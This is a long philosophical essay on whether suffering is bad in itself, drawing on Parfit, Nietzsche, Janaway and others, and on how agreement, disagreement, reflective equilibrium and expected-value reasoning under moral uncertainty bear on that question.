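Parfit thought that people had come closest to agreement on the badness claim. He defended what he called the double badness of suffering, the view that all suffering is in itself both bad for the sufferer and impersonally bad. He accepted that believers in retribution reject the second half. But he thought they must accept the first, because suffering could hardly be a punishment if it were not bad for the person punished.

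Friedrich Nietzsche seems to reject both claims. He mocks people who want to abolish suffering, and writes that the discipline of suffering has produced every enhancement of humanity so far. This worried Parfit, as Janaway explains in *Attitudes to suffering*, because Parfit believed that people know basic moral truths by intuition. If well-informed and unbiased people still disagreed with him about such truths, he would have to ask why his own intuitions should be trusted over theirs. He therefore predicted that people would come to hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

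Janaway finds Nietzsche's argument mainly in a passage of *The Gay Science* about people who rush to relieve others' distress. These helpers, Nietzsche complains, know nothing of the "whole inner sequence and interconnection" that gives a misfortune its meaning for the person who suffers it. In outline, the argument is:

1. Some suffering is an essential part of a process in which a person grows, for example by coming to understand more or by learning what they can bear.
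2. This kind of growth is part of a good life.
3. So a person can have reason to want suffering that is part of such a process.
4. Other suffering leads to nothing, and a person may have reason not to want it.
5. So suffering has no fixed value apart from its place in a life.

The first two steps are plausible. Janaway cites Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry, who wrote that she thought she would choose to have her bipolar disorder because it had made her feel more things, more deeply. He also cites psychological research on growth after trauma. It does not follow that suffering is good in itself, and Janaway doesn't think Nietzsche believed it was. *Nietzsche's Perspectives on Suffering* points out that Nietzsche writes with dismay about the guilt and self-torment that Christianity produced, which Nietzsche thought had no real meaning.

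The move to step 5 is less secure, because a painful operation is worth having even though the pain is bad. Janaway replies that the two cases differ. Nothing would be lost if the operation were painless, but growth *through suffering* can't occur without the suffering. Even so, Moore allowed that a bad thing might be part of a good whole and stay just as bad. Nietzsche could then accept everything up to step 4 and still agree with Parfit that suffering is bad in itself.

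Janaway thinks this combination is unstable, and borrows an argument from Jonathan Dancy. If a part helps to make a whole good, people have a reason to protect that part. It sounds incoherent to add that the part, being bad, always gives them a reason to get rid of it. Dancy concludes that a thing's value can change from one whole to another. Janaway compares suffering to a vivid yellow brushstroke that improves a van Gogh but would spoil a Vermeer. The stroke is equally vivid in both paintings, and suffering likewise always *feels* bad. But he thinks Nietzsche denies that we therefore have a reason not to want it.

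The combination seems less strange than Dancy suggests. People often have a reason against something and a stronger reason for it, as Ross's account of duties allows. Jamison could have had reason both to want her episodes of illness to stop and to value a life that included them. Persson (2023), in *Smärtans och lidandets intrinsikala dålighet*, replies to Janaway and another Nietzsche scholar, Andrew Huddleston, that suffering could not have the role they give it unless it were bad in itself for the sufferer. This is a good point about overcoming hardship, since enduring something that was never bad is not impressive. Delon answers that what matters is the resistance a person overcomes, not its badness. But if so, people could grow without suffering, since a difficult puzzle also offers resistance and Janaway himself doubts that someone absorbed in one is suffering.

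Step 4 causes a further problem. A patient might die an hour after being burned, before he can learn anything from the pain. If his suffering is bad because it is meaningless, it is hard to see why a meaningless sneeze is not just as bad. Janaway considers this objection and replies that suffering, unlike most meaningless events, feels bad and that people naturally try to avoid it. But he insists that neither point is a claim about value. So he has described how the agony differs from the sneeze without explaining why the difference makes the agony worse, which the badness claim does explain.

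### Whether Nietzsche would have agreed with Parfit

Parfit did not think that Nietzsche really disagreed with him. He thought Nietzsche had only *tried* to believe that suffering is not bad, under pressure to come to terms with his terrible illness, and that some of Nietzsche's late remarks were not sane. He also noted that Nietzsche often contradicts himself, and that Nietzsche seldom if ever used "bad" to mean something we have reason not to want. Parfit predicted that Nietzsche would have agreed with him if he had had the right concepts and been free of distorting influences.

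Janaway rejects each of these points. Nietzsche was sane when he wrote *The Gay Science*. His views changed over sixteen years of publishing, as most authors' would, but Parfit identifies no direct contradictions in them. Nietzsche calls many things harmful or unhealthy, which normally implies that those they harm have reason to avoid them. His remarks about the "inner sequence" suggest that if he had adopted Parfit's concept of badness, he would have denied that suffering is always bad in that sense.

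This is a persuasive interpretation of Nietzsche, but it is harder to say what he would have believed under ideal conditions, because nobody can create them. There is also a risk of treating disagreement itself as a sign of distortion, in which case no dissenter could count against Parfit's prediction. Delon quotes Huddleston's reply on Nietzsche's behalf that people who condemn all suffering may have a psychological distortion of their own, having grown too soft. Parfit had evidence that illness affected Nietzsche's thinking, but a comfortable life could also affect how a philosopher thinks.

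### Delon's version of the challenge

Janaway tries to show that Nietzsche's view is reasonable. Delon uses it to argue that nobody *knows* that suffering is bad in itself. On his reading of Nietzsche, an episode of suffering is valuable to the extent that a person can fit it into a compelling story of achievement against resistance. Nobody can tell what an episode is worth until the rest of the story has happened, so its value can't depend only on how it feels.

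Defenders of the badness claim often appeal to introspection. Delon replies with evidence that people are poor judges of their own minds. They sincerely report motives they did not have, and they predict badly what will make them happy and for how long. Culture also affects how they interpret what they feel. Some people say "ouch" when they bump a knee, before it starts to hurt, and people in some societies learn to experience the burn of chilli as exciting. Delon draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that people can introspect their sensations but have to infer their own judgements and decisions, much as they infer other people's. If Carruthers is right, the judgement that pain is bad is an interpretation rather than something people find in the pain.

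This evidence supports Kahane's distinction between knowing what a pain is like and knowing that it is bad, but it doesn't show that people are wrong about either. Most of Delon's examples concern motives, forecasts or mild sensations, not severe pain. They also raise a problem for Nietzsche's side. If people construct flattering stories about their own minds, someone's report that an illness made them deeper may be one of those stories. Delon can reply that the person doesn't have to discover that the suffering was valuable, because the story gives the suffering its value. But he would then be assuming that value depends on attitudes, which realists reject.

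### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is strong evidence when people judge independently. Suppose that ten doctors each examine a burn, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time about whether a burn needs surgery. All ten say that it does. Each doctor is one and a half times as likely to say so if the burn needs surgery as if it does not. If the odds were even beforehand, ten independent verdicts raise them to

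1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

which is a probability of about 98 per cent. If nine of the doctors simply copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. And if the hospital pays them so well for operations that they would have recommended surgery whatever they saw, their agreement shows nothing about the burn.

A shared cause therefore does not always make agreement worthless. If all ten doctors had relied on one accurate scan, their agreement would be about as reliable as the scan. Billions of people have found their own burns awful, but evolution gave them all much the same aversion, so their agreement is little more reliable than that single source. Street and her critics dispute whether the source is reliable, and finding more people who agree will not settle that dispute. People also take some of their confidence from one another. Pölzler and Wright report experiments in which participants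 who came to believe that others agreed with a moral claim treated it as more objective.

The same caution applies to philosophers. In the survey, 1,067 favoured realism and 449 favoured anti-realism. If they were independent judges who were each right just 51 per cent of the time, and the odds were even beforehand, that majority would put the odds in favour of realism at more than 50 billion to one. This calculation fails partly because the respondents are not independent. Over half worked in the United States and about 80 per cent described their tradition as analytic, so they have read many of the same books. There is also no independent evidence that philosophers do better than chance on this question. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they do not offer their results as a guide to it.

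Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who otherwise disagree. Egoists, utilitarians and believers in retribution can all accept that a burn is bad for the person who has it, although they draw different conclusions about what to do. Loyalty to a theory does not explain this agreement, but shared biology might.

### How much disagreement should lower confidence

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond to disagreement. On one view, someone who meets an equally capable and well-informed opponent should give both opinions equal weight. If one has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and the other 0.1, both should move to about 0.5. This view is close to Sidgwick's rule of neutrality. On another view, a person who has reasoned well may keep most of their confidence. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 70.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with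 the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19.4 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. But even if both people are rational, each may still learn something from the other's disagreement.

The equal-weight view requires a way to tell who is equally capable. In mathematics, people can compare past results. In ethics, someone who judges Nietzsche's competence by his opinion of suffering has already assumed an answer to the question in dispute. Without considering his moral opinions, they can judge him only by his general intelligence and learning. He is well qualified by that standard, but so are the many philosophers who think suffering is bad. A person who gave every qualified opinion equal weight would therefore lose some confidence in the badness claim, but probably not much.

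On Janaway's reading, Nietzsche denies that suffering is bad regardless of what else is true of it. He does not deny that it feels awful, or that much of it is bad for the people who undergo it. His dissent should therefore reduce confidence in the unconditional claim more than confidence that the burn is bad for the patient. Disagreement counts more heavily against universal benevolence, because many informed critics, including Ross and Broad, reject the principle itself.

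## Whether a basic moral truth needs an explanation

People with rival moral theories agree that a burn is bad for the person who has it, but disagree about what makes it bad. They can be justified in believing it is bad without being able to explain why, just as people were justified in believing that aspirin relieves pain before scientists worked out how. But most explanations of why pain is bad are more controversial than the claim itself. Philosophers may not have found the right explanation yet, or there may not be one.

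### Where moral explanations stop

Suppose a visitor unplugs a burn patient's call button as a joke. Most people would say this was wrong because it left the patient in pain with no way to get help. This explanation relies on the principle that it is wrong to leave people in pain for no good reason, which also explains why it is wrong for a nurse to ignore a patient's call. That principle may be true because pain is bad and people have a reason to prevent bad things. A utilitarian explains all of this, and also why breaking promises is wrong, by saying that acts are right to the extent that they promote well-being. Each explanation covers more cases than the one before, but each is also a moral claim, and someone can ask why it is true.

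If the explanations end at all, they end either with a moral truth that nothing explains or with something outside morality. In *Ethics has no foundation*, Sepielli uses "foundation" to mean something that supports moral claims without being a moral claim itself. Utilitarianism is not a foundation in this sense, and neither is the claim that acts are wrong when God forbids them, because people can dispute the moral importance of God's commands just as they dispute that of well-being. Candidates include Boyd's theory of how the word "good" gets its meaning and Philippa Foot's idea of natural goodness. Nobody finds it mysterious when doctors say that a kidney is working well, so perhaps goodness in a human being is no more mysterious.

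On an approach like Foot's, a burn might be bad because it interferes with the way human beings naturally function. But why is such interference bad? If the answer is another moral principle, the explanation still relies on morality. A naturalist can answer instead that badness simply is this kind of interference, and an identity may not need a further explanation. Once chemists had shown that water is H₂O, there was no further question about why the two always go together. So naturalists such as Hewitt, who identifies badness with a feeling, can end the explanation outside morality if they can establish the identity. Non-naturalists seem to need at least one moral truth that nothing explains.

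### Unexplained links between facts and values

A particular burn is bad because it is so unpleasant, but the general truth that unpleasant experiences are bad may have no explanation.

Every subject faces the regress of justification, and even physicists may reach laws that nothing explains. The badness of agony also seems a sensible place to stop. People usually accept "because it's agony" as an explanation, and hardly anyone would become more confident that agony is bad after learning that it interferes with human functioning.

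Realists often add that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. In *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, Schechter mentions necessity as one possible explanation of these truths, along with the idea that they follow from the nature of moral properties. Necessity alone explains little, because many necessary truths have a further explanation. For example, there could not have been a largest prime number, and Euclid's proof helps us see why.

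Necessity also makes the main objection harder to answer. If two burns are alike in every natural respect, including their causes and effects, it is impossible for only one of them to be bad. Non-naturalists think badness is a separate property from any natural one. But when two things are separate, one can usually occur without the other, as when someone presses a switch and the lamp stays dark, so it is odd that badness could never differ between the two burns. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, explains why non-naturalists find this hard to account for. They deny that moral facts cause natural facts or are identical with them, which are the obvious ways to explain why two kinds of fact always go together.

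Lutz describes Erik Wielenberg's answer, which is that natural facts *make* moral facts obtain. A burn's unpleasantness makes it bad, and this holds as a general law. The law explains why two burns never differ only in badness, and it leaves less unexplained because it replaces countless separate coincidences. But it does not explain why unpleasantness makes experiences bad rather than good. That seems to be a weakness of non-naturalism but not a refutation, since rival views have weaknesses too. Constructivists, for instance, seem to need an unexplained claim that people's values give them reasons.

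If unexplained truths count against a moral theory, a theory with fewer of them is better. That favours universal benevolence over Ross's list of separate duties, but it favours egoism just as much, since egoism also has only one principle. A parent can also insist, as a basic truth, that one's own child matters more. So even if some moral truths need no explanation, we still have to find out which ones they are.

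### How mathematicians defend axioms

Mathematicians also start from claims that they do not prove. In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) distinguishes two ways of defending such claims in set theory. An intrinsic defence appeals to an axiom's obviousness or to the concept of a set. An extrinsic defence appeals to the axiom's consequences, such as the theorems it lets mathematicians prove. Claims that seemed obvious have sometimes turned out to be false, such as the claim that every property determines a set.

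Mathematicians used both kinds of defence in the dispute over the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each. If the sets are pairs of shoes, we can specify such a set by taking every left shoe. With infinitely many pairs of identical socks, there is no rule for picking one sock from each pair, but the axiom implies that such a set still exists. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo caused a furor by using the axiom to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each non-empty subset has a first member.

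Zermelo replied in 1908 that Cantor, Dedekind and others had long used the axiom without stating it, which he thought only its self-evidence could explain. Maddy notes that even some of its severest critics had used it without noticing. Zermelo also listed seven results that he thought nobody could obtain without it. The Dutch mathematician B. L. van der Waerden used the axiom in a 1930 algebra textbook, but colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the second edition in 1937. Other algebraists protested so strongly at the limited theory that remained that he restored the axiom in 1950.

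The claim that suffering is bad has a good intrinsic defence, since it seems obvious to most people. Some doubters may also rely on it without noticing, like a nihilist who insists that a child should have an anaesthetic "because it will hurt". But the nihilist can say that he just doesn't want the child to suffer. Unnoticed use of an axiom is better evidence in mathematics, where mathematicians can check whether a proof works without it.

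The badness claim also has an extrinsic defence, since it helps to explain why torture is wrong, why surgeons should use anaesthetics and why it matters how farmers treat pigs. A medical ethics textbook that left it out would lose at least as much as van der Waerden's second edition lost by leaving out the axiom of choice. However, a weaker axiom might explain nearly as much. If suffering were bad except when it was deserved or helped someone to grow, nearly all torture would still be wrong. Maddy reports that the French critics of the axiom of choice eventually separated the versions they could accept from those they could not. Similarly, people can reject universal benevolence but accept a weak principle of altruism, which explains why a bystander should press a call button.

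Universal benevolence also implies things many people find unacceptable, such as that a parent should give the last painkiller to a stranger whose burn is worse than their child's. Its defenders reply that this reaction is just partiality. The algebraists who protested to van der Waerden largely agreed about which theorems they wanted back, but moral philosophers disagree about which consequences are welcome, so they have to decide which moral judgements to trust before they can test an axiom by its consequences.

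Mathematics seems to have a further advantage over morality, because physicists need it to explain their observations and never seem to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane (2024) nevertheless argues in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* that mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or empirically justified than moral ones. This is controversial, and Paul Horwich, for example, thinks that ordinary mathematics is justified by its use in science. Even if Horwich is right, realists about mathematics still have to explain how mathematicians' beliefs came to match the facts.

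### Benacerraf's problem

In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about numbers if numbers are abstract objects that cause nothing. Lutz sets out the problem roughly like this:

1. People know a fact only if there is a suitable causal connection between the fact and their belief.
2. If mathematical facts are independent of minds, they have no causal connection with anything.
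3. So if mathematical facts are independent of minds, nobody knows them.

The same reasoning applies to moral facts that cause nothing. But few philosophers now accept line 1. People can know that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause their belief today. Even Alvin Goldman, who developed the causal theory of knowledge, exempted knowledge that does not depend on experience, and most people think mathematical knowledge is of this kind.

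Hartry Field restated the problem without line 1. He let realists assume that their mathematical beliefs are true, and asked them to explain why those beliefs match the facts so well. He compared them to someone who claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, despite having no connection to it. If the match seems impossible to explain, that is a reason to doubt that it exists. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, compares the explanation Field wants with the evolutionary explanation of why eyesight is reliable. The evolutionary explanation would not convince someone who doubted all observation, but it makes other people's trust in their eyes more secure.

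Schechter separates two questions a moral realist might answer. The first is how people's way of forming moral beliefs produces true ones. This is fairly easy to explain, because people might be disposed to accept correct principles, such as that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, and to apply them to what they observe. The second is how people came to be disposed to accept the correct principles if moral facts never influenced them, which is much harder to explain.

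### Many set theories and many moralities

Mathematical realists can escape Field's problem by adopting pluralism, a move that moral realists cannot easily copy. Koellner (2022) recalls in *Truth in Mathematics* that the discovery of non-Euclidean geometries in the nineteenth century undermined the idea that Euclid's is the one true geometry. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel line through the point, while another geometry allows many. Each is true of a different kind of space. Pluralists say the same about sets. They think the axiom of choice is true of one kind of set and false of other things, which Clarke-Doane calls "shmets".

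If there are facts to match almost any consistent axioms, mathematicians who had rejected the axiom of choice would have had true beliefs about a different kind of set. It would then be no surprise that mathematicians' beliefs match the facts. Which axiom is *really* true would no longer be a serious question, although mathematicians would still have to decide which kind of set to work with.

Suppose there are many moralities, just as mathematical pluralists think there are many kinds of set. One dose of painkiller is left, and a patient ought₁ to give it to his neighbour, whose burn is worse, but ought₂ to keep it. Mathematicians can study both sets and shmets, but the patient cannot both keep the dose and give it away. He could know every moral fact and still not know what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that pluralism leaves open the question people hope morality will answer. He accepts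 that mathematical pluralism also leaves open the practical question of which kind of set to use, but he points out that nobody expects mathematical facts alone to settle what to do.

Most moral realists would reply that there is only one genuine "ought". Clarke-Doane thinks this does not help. If the patient's knowledge that he ought₁ to give up the dose settled what to do, it would still settle this after he learned that he ought₂ to keep it, since he would not have forgotten anything. But what to do is then an open question, so the first piece of knowledge cannot have settled it on its own. Calling ought₁ privileged or authoritative only raises the question of why this kind of privilege should matter.

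This argument is less convincing than the point about pluralism. The patient could reasonably ignore an arbitrarily defined sense of "ought" in which he ought to throw the dose out of the window. But someone who sincerely concludes that he ought, all things considered, to hand over the dose seems to have finished deliberating, even if he is too selfish to do it. In a later reply to Sarah McGrath, Clarke-Doane (2024, *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*) says that settling what to do is an act, and that no fact can take its place. If he is right, even a fully explained principle of altruism would not settle whether to hand over the dose.

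### Dogramaci's comparison with induction

Debunkers such as Street argue that if moral realism is true, nobody can explain why moral beliefs are reliable. Dogramaci (2016), in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability*, replies that the same standard would discredit induction, which is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. He starts with an explanation that a realist might offer:

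1. My ancestors' way of forming moral beliefs helped them survive.
2. If it helped them survive, it was reliable.
3. If their way was reliable, so is mine.
4. So my way of forming moral beliefs is reliable.

Debunkers challenge line 2. The realist can defend it by saying that the moral beliefs that help people survive, such as the belief that parents should care for their children, are mostly true. But the realist is trying to explain why those beliefs are reliable. Dogramaci suggests that debunkers object because they accept the rule that an explanation of a method's reliability is inadequate if it uses the method to supply a premise that by itself guarantees most of the method's results.

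The argument has the same form if we replace moral beliefs with beliefs about things people have not observed. Line 2 is then easy to defend, since ancestors who could not predict which berries were poisonous would not have lived long. The difficulty is in line 3. The berries that poisoned our ancestors will poison us only if nature goes on working as it did. We rely on induction to support that assumption, which in turn guarantees that most inductive predictions are true. By the debunkers' rule, nobody has adequately explained why induction is reliable.

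Dogramaci thinks it would be absurd to give up induction. He concludes that either people may keep beliefs whose reliability has no adequate explanation, or a circular explanation is good enough, or line 2 needs no defence. Any of these would protect moral realism. Debunkers could answer that line 3, unlike line 2, is plausible without support, but he doubts this difference is big enough to refute realism.

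A better reply for debunkers concerns the connection between beliefs and facts. Schechter gives the example of someone who believes that there will be a newspaper tomorrow. Facts about the publisher help to explain both the belief and the newspaper, even though the newspaper does not cause the belief. Similarly, if nature is uniform, the same laws explain why the berries poisoned people in the past, why people now avoid them and why they will still be poisonous next year. The defence of induction is circular, but it describes such a connection, whereas the defence of line 2 includes only the claim that moral beliefs match the facts.

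In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) accept that people may rely on their moral beliefs without first proving that they are reliable. But they think that realists lose this entitlement if they admit that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs. Similarly, if you have been using a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on you, you should stop believing the answers once you realise that people's feelings have no influence on them. Someone who trusts induction does not have to make a similar admission.

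Realists can also look for a common explanation. Perhaps a burn's unpleasantness both makes it bad and leads people to believe that it is bad, which is roughly how Skarsaune answered Street. Korman and Locke deny that this helps. The case certainly differs from the newspaper. Anyone can investigate how publishers produce newspapers, but the claim that unpleasantness makes burns bad is the same unexplained truth that non-naturalists started with, and the evidence for it comes from the beliefs they want to vindicate. The comparison with induction shows that circularity alone does not discredit moral beliefs, but non-naturalists still have more to explain than people who trust induction, or than naturalists who identify badness with unpleasantness.

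Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, imagines creatures that survive only if they get into a cave. At one cave they must say "open sesame", and at another they must name the colour a traffic light is showing. Evolution could favour success at either cave. He compares perception to reading the light, and belief in basic moral truths, which never change, to knowing the password. But a password opens the cave only if it is correct, whereas believing that parents should feed their children helps the children survive whether or not the belief is true. Dogramaci also relies on assumptions about how beliefs get their meaning. If "ought" referred to whatever evolution led people to favour, their beliefs would be true, but creatures that evolved differently would have true beliefs about a different "ought". That would bring back the problem with pluralism.

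### Objectivity without a foundation

Sepielli thinks that people look for a foundation because they treat moral disputes like disputes about the weather. If someone said that it would snow tomorrow and that nothing explained this, we would be right to doubt it. He thinks moral disputes are more like one that William James described, about a man who chases a squirrel around a tree. The man is north of the squirrel, then west, south and east of it, but he is always behind it. People who disagree about whether he has gone around the squirrel still expect to see and hear exactly the same things. Similarly, the world looks the same whether utilitarianism is true or false. But moral disputes matter, unlike the one about the squirrel, because they affect what people do and whom they blame.

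On this quietist view, theories about what exists or how words refer are irrelevant to basic moral questions. Such theories could only show whether moral beliefs represent the world accurately, which is not the purpose of moral beliefs. Ethics can still be objective, since torture is wrong because it hurts people a lot, not because anyone disapproves of it. Sepielli imagines an adviser who has true beliefs about everything non-moral and reasons perfectly. A moral belief is true if adding it to the adviser's beliefs would lead the adviser to recommend all and only right actions.

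An egoist can use the same test. The adviser tells the patient to keep the last dose if we add egoism and to give it away if we add universal benevolence, and each piece of advice is right according to the principle we added. We can use the test to choose between the principles only if we already know which acts are right. Clarke-Doane makes a similar objection to T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that a well-defined and coherent way of talking yields truths if it does not conflict with other subjects, such as science. Rival moralities could all meet these conditions, and the patient would still have to choose between them.

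A quietist can reply that people should choose by moral argument, and that egoism is false because the neighbour's pain matters. Sepielli admits that he begs the question against sceptics, but says that everyone who makes positive claims faces the same difficulty, and that a theory can be accepted because it makes sense of many subjects at once. This is a fair answer to someone who demands a neutral proof, but it does not help when moral argument has already failed to settle the question, as it had for Sidgwick when he compared egoism with benevolence. This objection is weaker against the badness claim, because few people defend a morality in which suffering counts for nothing.

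## How uncertainty about basic moral claims could be reduced

A burn patient who has heard all these arguments may still be unsure whether his neighbour's pain gives him a reason to help. According to realists, the answer doesn't depend on his attitudes, just as the depth of his burn doesn't, so he could reflect for the rest of his life and still be wrong. According to constructivists such as Street, the answer depends on what he would endorse if all his values fitted together. He may be wrong about that today, but if reflection ever made his values fit together, he could no longer be wrong about whether he has a reason to help.

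In practice, someone unsure about a basic moral claim should inquire in much the same way whether realism or constructivism is true, by learning the facts, watching for bias and comparing their principles with their judgements about cases. But if reflection leaves them sure that strangers count for little, a constructivist can say that they have their answer, while a realist still has to ask whether their conviction is true. A constructivist also has to allow that there may be no single answer, because the same person might have settled on different values after meeting the arguments in a different order.

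Expressivists have trouble even describing moral uncertainty. Someone can be certain that an itch is slightly bad but very unsure whether a fish's suffering is terrible. If calling something bad expresses opposition to it, the strength of the opposition seems to show how bad the speaker thinks it is, which leaves nothing to show how sure the speaker is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) conclude in *Moral Uncertainty* that such views have a very hard time accounting for moral uncertainty, and that the prospects of a solution look bleak.

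### Adjusting principles and judgements

Nelson Goodman introduced reflective equilibrium, the method of making principles and judgements fit together, in 1955 to explain how people justify rules of inductive reasoning. John Rawls later applied it to justice.

Suppose a mother accepts universal benevolence. She then imagines a fire on a hospital ward. Her daughter is in one bed and a boy she has never met is in another, and she can carry only one of them out. She now has two beliefs that conflict:

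1. Everyone's good gives me an equally strong reason to promote it.
2. I have more reason to save my daughter than to save the boy.

She could defend the principle as Sidgwick does, by arguing that parents do the most good by looking after their own children. But she finds she would judge the case the same way even if saving the boy would do exactly as much good. She is surer of line 2 than of line 1, so she revises the principle. She now holds that everyone's good gives her a reason, and that the good of people close to her gives her a stronger one.

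The new principle also seems to let her give the last painkiller to her daughter, who has a mild burn, instead of to the boy, who has a severe one. If she were the nurse in charge, it would let her treat her daughter first. She had always assumed that she could put her daughter first in anything. But she would be furious if the boy's father were the nurse and did the same for his son, and she can find no relevant difference between the cases. So she changes her judgement about the nurse and limits the principle. Parents may give their children some extra weight, but not enough for a mild burn to outweigh a severe one, and people in charge of a ward may give their own children none.

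The comparison with the boy's father did not depend on a general principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes comparing similar cases directly as a separate kind of reasoning that can support or undermine the results of reflective equilibrium. A "wide" reflective equilibrium also takes in relevant background theories, for example about personal identity. Such theories could reopen the mother's question. If she came to think that evolution would have produced her conviction about the fire even if it were false, she might trust it less and go back to universal benevolence. Another parent who started from the same two beliefs might never have given up line 1.

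Critics object that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be prejudiced. A slave owner may believe that some people are naturally inferior and that superior people should rule, and find no conflict between these beliefs. David Copp asked why the judgements people keep after reflection, which may just be the ones they are least willing to give up, should be more likely to be true than the ones they abandon.

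Defenders reply that every inquiry has to take some beliefs for granted until there is a reason to revise them. They can add that prejudices are often less coherent than they look. John Woolman pointed out to fellow Christians that they believed in the equal worth of every human being yet tolerated slavery. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that education would make women better wives and mothers, the roles her opponents assigned to them. Both started from something their audience already accepted. Their examples show that reflection can weaken a prejudice when the person who has it also has a belief that conflicts with it. They don't show that reflection would change the mind of someone like Street's coherent Caligula, who has no such belief.

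Copp's question is harder for realists than for constructivists, who think a value judgement is true because it survives reflection. It also affects the two claims differently. Almost everyone still believes that suffering is bad after reflecting on it, so the worry is that everyone may share a bias that reflection does not remove. Some people still accept universal benevolence after reflection and others do not, so reflection cannot settle their disagreement.

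### Choosing under moral uncertainty

People often have to act before they have finished reflecting. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people should then treat moral uncertainty much as they treat uncertainty about the weather. A person assigns a credence, from 0 to 1, to each moral view. Each option also has a value under each view, which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it are. If the values are comparable, she multiplies each one by her credence in that view, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

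Suppose a woman can pay for her brother's operation or for operations on six strangers. She has a credence of 0.6 in the view that only her relatives' good gives her reasons, and 0.4 in universal benevolence:

| Option | Only relatives count (0.6) | Universal benevolence (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: her brother's operation | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B: the strangers' operations | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

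The expected value of A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8, so she should pay for her brother. The more likely view also recommends this, but it can recommend a different act from the one with the highest expected value. If she could help twelve strangers, B would be worth 24 on universal benevolence and its expected value would be 9.6. She should then help the strangers, even though she still thinks it more likely than not that she has no reason to help them.

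The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one view is worth the same as a unit on the other. In the table, her brother's operation is worth 10 if only relatives count and 2 if everyone counts equally, as though accepting universal benevolence meant caring less about him. Accepting it could instead mean caring about strangers as much as she now cares about him. His operation would then be worth 10 on both views, and the strangers' operations would be worth 60 if everyone counts equally. The expected values would be 10 for A and 24 for B, so the same credences would lead her to choose B instead of A.

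MacAskill and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of Sophie, who first thinks that her family matters more than strangers and then becomes unsure. If she was drawn to impartiality because it is simpler, they think she should probably lower the weight she gives her family to that of strangers. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is that these particular people are her relatives, she should raise the weight she gives strangers to that of her family. This is sensible advice, but many people will have been moved by both thoughts, or will not know what moved them. They would have to divide their credence between the two versions of impartiality, and the result may depend heavily on how they divide it.

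Some views cannot be compared in this way. For views that only rank options, the book recommends a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking. For views that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale, it recommends rescaling them so that each view's values have the same spread. Neither rule requires anyone to say how many units a brother is worth, but both rely on a convention to set how much influence each view gets.

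Views with enormous stakes cause a further difficulty. In an example from the same book, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, but has a 1 per cent credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he weights each view's stakes by his credence in it, the infinite wrong outweighs the ten lives and he should not lie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that non-moral uncertainty raises the same problem, since a small chance of an infinitely good heaven would also outweigh everything else, and they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. The reply is fair, but it means that expected value is a reliable guide only if we ignore extreme views.

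### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the woman could find out which view is true before she pays for anything. There is a 0.6 chance that she would learn that only relatives count and choose A, which would be worth 10. There is a 0.4 chance that she would learn that universal benevolence is true and choose B, which would be worth 12. So the expected value of finding out first is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8.

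Acting now is worth 6.8, so the answer is worth 4. She should be willing to give up anything worth less than 4 to get the answer, for example by accepting a delay that made either operation slightly less useful.

The answer is valuable only because it might change her choice. She would pay for her brother without it, so learning that only relatives count would change nothing. If she learned that universal benevolence is true, she would switch from an option worth 2 to one worth 12. The answer therefore gives her a 0.4 chance of gaining 10, which is worth 4.

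No actual inquiry into ethics is this reliable. Suppose hers would point to the true view with probability r, whichever view that is. With probability 0.4r it would rightly lead her to switch, and she would gain 10. With probability 0.6(1 − r) it would wrongly lead her to switch, and she would lose 10. So the inquiry is worth

4r − 6(1 − r) = 10r − 6.

If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 2, half as much as if it were always right, and at 60 per cent it is worth nothing.

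MacAskill and his co-authors give a larger example, in which the question is whether a hen's suffering matters. The head of a foundation has $10 million. Spending it on anti-malaria nets would provide a year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years. Spending it on campaigns against cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no value, but has a 1 per cent credence that each hen's better life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In that case the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years, so their expected value is 38,000 years, and she should buy nets. But if she could learn the answer for certain, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch to the campaigns and do 3.7 million years' worth of extra good. The expected value of learning the answer is therefore 37,000 years, which is what $3.7 million would buy in nets.

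Consulting the philosophical literature instead would be worth about $2.3 million to her if she expected the weight of argument to be right 90 per cent of the time. It would be worth about $300,000 at 75 per cent and nothing at 70 per cent, because at 70 per cent she would buy the nets whatever she read.

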